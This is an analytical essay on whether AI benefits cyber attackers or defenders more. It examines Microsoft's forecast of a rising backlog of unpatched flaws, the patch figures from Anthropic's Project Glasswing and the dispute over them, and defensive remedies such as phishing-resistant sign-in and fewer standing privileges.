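AI lets one person direct attacks on dozens of organizations, but it also helps defenders. Microsoft's claim about which side gains more is mainly about timing. Coker reports that, according to Microsoft, attackers get AI's advantages first, and WinFuture adds that defenders could gain from similar possibilities in the long run. Microsoft's cheat sheet predicts that the number of known but unpatched flaws will rise sharply for several years before it declines. Neither the cheat sheet nor WinFuture specifies how many years the rise will last or how high the number will go, so the forecast will be hard to test.

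Attackers can benefit from AI before defenders do and still fail most of the time. For example, if defenders stopped 99% of attacks last year and stop 98.5% this year, the share of attacks that succeed has risen by half.

### What counts as an advantage

| Meaning | What attackers would have gained |
|---|---|
| Speed | less time from flaw to exploit, or from entry to theft |
| Cost | fewer hours or dollars per attempt |
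| Successful attacks | more victims |
| Total harm | more money, data or services that victims lose |

AI can benefit attackers without increasing the harm they do. Suppose a gang breaks into ten companies a year and AI cuts its costs from $10,000 to $1,000 per break-in. The gang saves $90,000 a year, but its victims lose the same amount as before. Harm rises only if the gang uses the savings to attack more companies, or if cheaper attacks draw in new criminals.

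Microsoft's evidence is strongest on cost and the speed of some tasks. It is weaker on the number of successful attacks, because the figures on how attackers get in are shares of incidents, not totals. Microsoft's ten takeaways and opening statement include no figure for total harm.

### The argument for an attackers' lead

The accounts of Microsoft's report contain the pieces of an argument about software flaws:

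- AI makes flaws cheaper to find for attackers and defenders alike.
- An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they have an exploit.
- A defender has to write a fix, test it and get it onto every affected machine.
- AI speeds up those repairs less than it speeds up the search.

If all of this is true, software flaws are found faster than they are fixed, and attackers have more unpatched flaws to choose from. The argument doesn't cover phishing, because a software patch can't stop an employee from trusting a fraudulent caller.

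### Both sides can search more cheaply

AI has almost certainly made vulnerabilities easier to find. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on the CyberGym benchmark rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, although CyberGym mostly tests whether models can confirm vulnerabilities, not discover them. A search of real software is better evidence. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Anthropic sold access to that model, so an attacker could have tried a similar search.

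Defenders of proprietary software may gain more from AI than attackers because they have the source code, while outsiders have to work from the binary. But most proprietary products contain open-source parts that anyone can read. Defenders of open-source software have a different advantage because they know what the code is supposed to do and can fix it.

Defenders can also get the strongest models first. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme and created three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

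A head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws before it ends. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks, so a lead that began in April would end around November. By November 2, open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 12%. The 200 or so organizations in Glasswing may have done much better with their own software, but everyone else benefits only when the fixes reach them.

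### What attackers do with a flaw they have found

An attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it without anyone's permission, even if the exploit crashes one machine in ten. A software maker would be in serious trouble if it shipped an update that failed that often. This difference long predates AI, but it matters more when both sides can find flaws quickly.

The main objection is that attackers exploit very few of the flaws available to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Besides a flaw, attackers need a victim who runs the software, a way to reach it and a way to profit, and thousands of extra flaws don't provide those.

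However, an attacker needs only one suitable flaw, and a longer list is more likely to contain one that fits a particular target. The number could also be low because maintainers fixed the worst flaws before attackers learned of them, which would be a success for defenders. VulnCheck's count can't distinguish this from the possibility that most of the flaws were of no use to attackers.

### Stockpiles

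Well-resourced attackers could also stockpile flaws for later use, WinFuture reports. A spy agency might keep quiet about a flaw in a rival country's phone network for years and use it only in a crisis. AI makes such a stockpile easier to build, and defenders can't count flaws that nobody has used or reported.

But AI also makes it harder for attackers to keep a collection of unpatched flaws. If defenders search the same code with similar models, they will find some of the same flaws and patch them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws Anthropic found before Anthropic reported them. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 (about 23%) of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger as duplicates. Anthropic's own models may have reported some of these flaws twice, so 23% isn't a reliable estimate of how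 often independent searchers find the same flaw.

Suppose defenders find and fix a fifth of an attacker's secret flaws every six months. Of 100 flaws, 80 would still work after six months and 64 after a year. The attacker then has a reason to use them before defenders fix them. Better searching by defenders could therefore cause more attacks at first, even though it leaves attackers with fewer working flaws in the end. Google's count of exploited zero-days jumped in August 2026, but one month is too little to show that this effect has started.

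### Project Glasswing's results

Glasswing is the largest test so far of whether defenders can turn a lead in AI into safer software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Most partners found hundreds each in their own software, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Techzine reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical.

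Outsiders can't check how many of these the partners have fixed. They can follow the open-source part, because Anthropic publishes a dashboard and a ledger. The ledger lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic had the details at the time, without revealing the flaw to attackers now. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

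| Open-source findings | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three patches a day. The share of reports patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled.

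Most of the work is held up even earlier, at human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic also says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

Some of the delay is harmless, because maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details, and many of the reports are recent. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed longer to design patches, according to a passage of Anthropic's May update reposted on longform.social. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported.

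### The dispute over Glasswing

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who wrote both of the company's reviews, calls the November figures "a staggering failure". He counts only 217 fixes, including just 15 new ones between September 8 and November 2, when Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that both sets of figures are accurate but count different things. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of safety, because a patch protects users even if nobody updates the ledger. At the average pace since May, maintainers would have released nearly 180 patches in the period for which Garrity counts 15, so his figure probably reflects delays in updating the ledger more than delays in fixing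 flaws.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. The figure covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. It counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. It fairly measures whether the model finds real bugs, but it overstates how many reports are useful.

The data-transfer library curl had a much worse experience. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, while VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. VulnCheck links these reports to Anthropic's new OSS Scanner, which sends findings to projects that have signed up, without a human checking them first. If so, the reports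 don't contradict the 94.2% figure, because nobody had reviewed them. They do show how much work the review saves. Since late October, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly because it receives so many.

The scanner moves the bottleneck from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, but the projects furthest behind get the least help.

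Inflated severity ratings make sorting harder still. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. At Claude's rate, a maintainer with 20 reports and time for five would see about 18 rated high or critical, so the ratings would give little help in choosing which five to handle.

Cornelißen's own, much smaller effort sent 120 reports to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80% of them. He credits this rate to checking his findings before reporting them. He sent an average of eight reports per project and Anthropic sent about seven and a half, so the load on each project can't explain the difference in fix rates. He may have picked more responsive projects, though. He also has a service to promote, as does VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

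### Will the backlog shrink?

Glasswing's unpatched reports are a small example of what Microsoft expects across all software. The number of new flaws is growing. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by early November, a pace that would reach about 109,000 by year's end.

Microsoft's expectation of an eventual decline makes sense if software contains a limited stock of flaws that defenders can use up. Imagine 10,000 findable flaws, of which AI finds half of those remaining each year, while defenders fix up to 2,000 a year. The backlog depends heavily on whether programmers keep adding new flaws:

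| End of year | Backlog with no new flaws | Backlog with 2,000 new flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 2,750 | 5,250 |
| 4 | 1,375 | 5,625 |
| 5 | 0 | about 5,800 |

If no new flaws appear, the backlog peaks in the second year and is gone by the fifth, much as Microsoft predicts. If 2,000 new flaws appear each year, it levels off near 6,000 and never declines. Microsoft's forecast would then come true only if defenders fixed flaws faster or programmers wrote safer code.

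The stock of findable flaws also isn't fixed, because stronger models find flaws that weaker ones missed. Companies now produce code faster with AI, which could add or remove flaws, depending on how well they check the code. "Eventually declining" is therefore a reasonable hope, but the finite-stock argument alone doesn't establish it.

A large backlog doesn't necessarily lead to many break-ins. If the number of exploited Microsoft flaws stays as flat as in KBY Technologies' count, the backlog's main effect will be more work for defenders, who will have to search through more flaws to find the few that matter.

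### Faster repairs, and proofs that avoid them

Defenders still have to install a patch after it is released. Microsoft's October updates fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities, including a Windows zero-day that attackers had already exploited (Kovacs, 2026). *Microsoft's 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (Windows Forum, 2026) reports that in a sample of company devices, fewer than half had installed an update two weeks after its release. One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so a company's workload doesn't grow in proportion to the number of flaws, but a large update also changes more things that could break.

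AI can speed up repairs too. OpenAI's pipeline for the Linux kernel, for example, ends with a proposed patch. Models can also write automated tests, and WinFuture reports that a lack of these slows companies down. A company that runs its own web service could find a flaw and deploy the fix within hours. It's much harder to see how AI would speed up a repair to a hospital scanner that the manufacturer has to recertify.

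Formal verification could avoid some repairs. It means proving mathematically that a program can't do certain things, such as access memory it shouldn't. Another program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found. Such proofs used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

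This is the best evidence that AI can help defenders in a way that attackers can't copy. A proof rules out every flaw of a given type at once, whereas finding one flaw leaves any others undiscovered. For one library for RISC-V chips, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, and a memory proof wouldn't reveal that a program fails to ask for a password. People still have to decide which properties matter, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software in use.

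### The cost of patching in a hurry

Defenders can also do damage by rushing. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) describes a week of failures at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. That same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

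The link to AI is indirect. Organizations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and a hasty patch can break a working system. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage. That is one confirmed case among several, so it would be wrong to attribute all of that week's outages to AI. Still, a count of prevented break-ins would leave out this kind of harm.

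A company should test a patch before installing it if waiting has a lower expected cost than skipping the tests. Suppose a break-in would cost $5 million and there is a 0.5% chance that attackers use the flaw during two weeks of testing. Waiting then costs $25,000 on average. If an untested patch has a 3% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, skipping the tests costs $15,000 on average, so the company should patch at once. For a system that attackers can't reach from the internet, the chance of an attack might be 0.1%. Waiting would then cost only $5,000 on average, and the company should test first. AI-driven exploitation raises the expected cost of waiting, while better automated tests lower the expected cost of patching at once.

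### Outside experts

The claim that fixing vulnerabilities is the slow part of the process has wide support. Todd reports that experts see remediation as the bottleneck, and Anthropic says the same about its own programme, even though many discoveries and few fixes don't make it look good.

It is less certain that attackers have turned this into more break-ins. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 sees a surge in discovery without a matching rise in exploitation. Garrity agrees that AI is effective at finding vulnerabilities, but thinks the evidence "still doesn't match the launch narrative" of Glasswing. His criticism casts doubt on the gains of both sides in Microsoft's comparison. Defenders have gained less than Anthropic hoped if few of the flaws are fixed, and attackers have gained little from them if they have exploited only two of 442.

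These views are compatible with Microsoft's if "advantage" means speed and cost, but not if it means more victims. Beek's and Garrity's evidence is also about vulnerabilities, so it doesn't rule out that attackers have gained more from AI in phishing or after breaking in.

### Microsoft's remedies

Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, highlights the least novel part of Microsoft's advice. Few of the main remedies depend on AI, and several don't try to win the race to patch:

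| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | a victim can't hand over a reusable password |
| Fewer standing privileges | a break-in gives the attacker less |
| Faster patching | attackers have less time to use a known flaw |
| Linked security data | defenders notice an intruder sooner |
| AI-run defence | defenders respond at the attacker's speed |

The argument about patches leaves out deception, which AI makes easier. Phishing-resistant sign-in helps defend against it. A passkey, for example, is a secret stored on the user's device that works only with the genuine website. An AI-written email may still lure an employee to a fake page, but the page receives nothing that the attacker can use to sign in later. This protection doesn't weaken as the emails get better, but it doesn't stop ClickFix or the theft of credentials that belong to programs.

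A standing privilege is a right that an account holds all the time, even when its owner doesn't need it. If administrators have to request powerful rights for an hour at a time, a login stolen overnight is much less useful to an attacker. Attackers can still use a flaw at once, but they gain less from it. Microsoft's red team attributes most of what it exploits in this area to standing privileges, not AI, so the remedy works equally well against a person, a script or an agent. Microsoft also wants each AI agent to have its own identity, separate from any employee's, and a named person who is responsible for it.

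Faster patching directly addresses the slow repairs. Microsoft recommends that companies measure how quickly they reduce a risk. They can sometimes reduce it before a patch is ready by taking a system off the internet. Speed alone would be a poor target, as the outages show, because a company that rewarded its staff only for fast patches would probably get more broken systems.

Linking security data helps when an attacker is already inside. A sign-in from a new country, a new credential on an application and a large download may each look innocent to the team that sees it, but all three within ten minutes look like theft. Microsoft (2026) argues in its opening statement that connected signals are worth more than any single signal. This is plausible, especially when the attackers are agents that move between email, cloud and identity systems faster than three separate teams can talk to each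 other.

Of the remedies, AI-run defence most directly addresses the gap between attackers' and defenders' speed, but it has the least published evidence. In a leaflet on the previous edition, Microsoft (2026) says it blocked $4 billion of fraud in the year to April 2025 and 1.6 million attempts an hour to create fake accounts. These totals don't show what AI added, because Microsoft doesn't compare them with an earlier year or with defences that don't use AI. The ten takeaways and the opening statement also contain no measured gain in the time to detect or stop an intruder. Microsoft sells such defences, so it has the data for this comparison and a good reason to publish a favourable result.

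Automatic responses also make mistakes at scale. Microsoft analyses 31 million identity risk detections a day across its customers. If an automated system responded to each one and wrongly suspended an account 0.1% of the time, it would lock out 31,000 legitimate users or programs every day. A company can reduce the damage by automating only steps that are easy to reverse, such as asking a user to sign in again, and having a person decide whether to shut down a payroll server.
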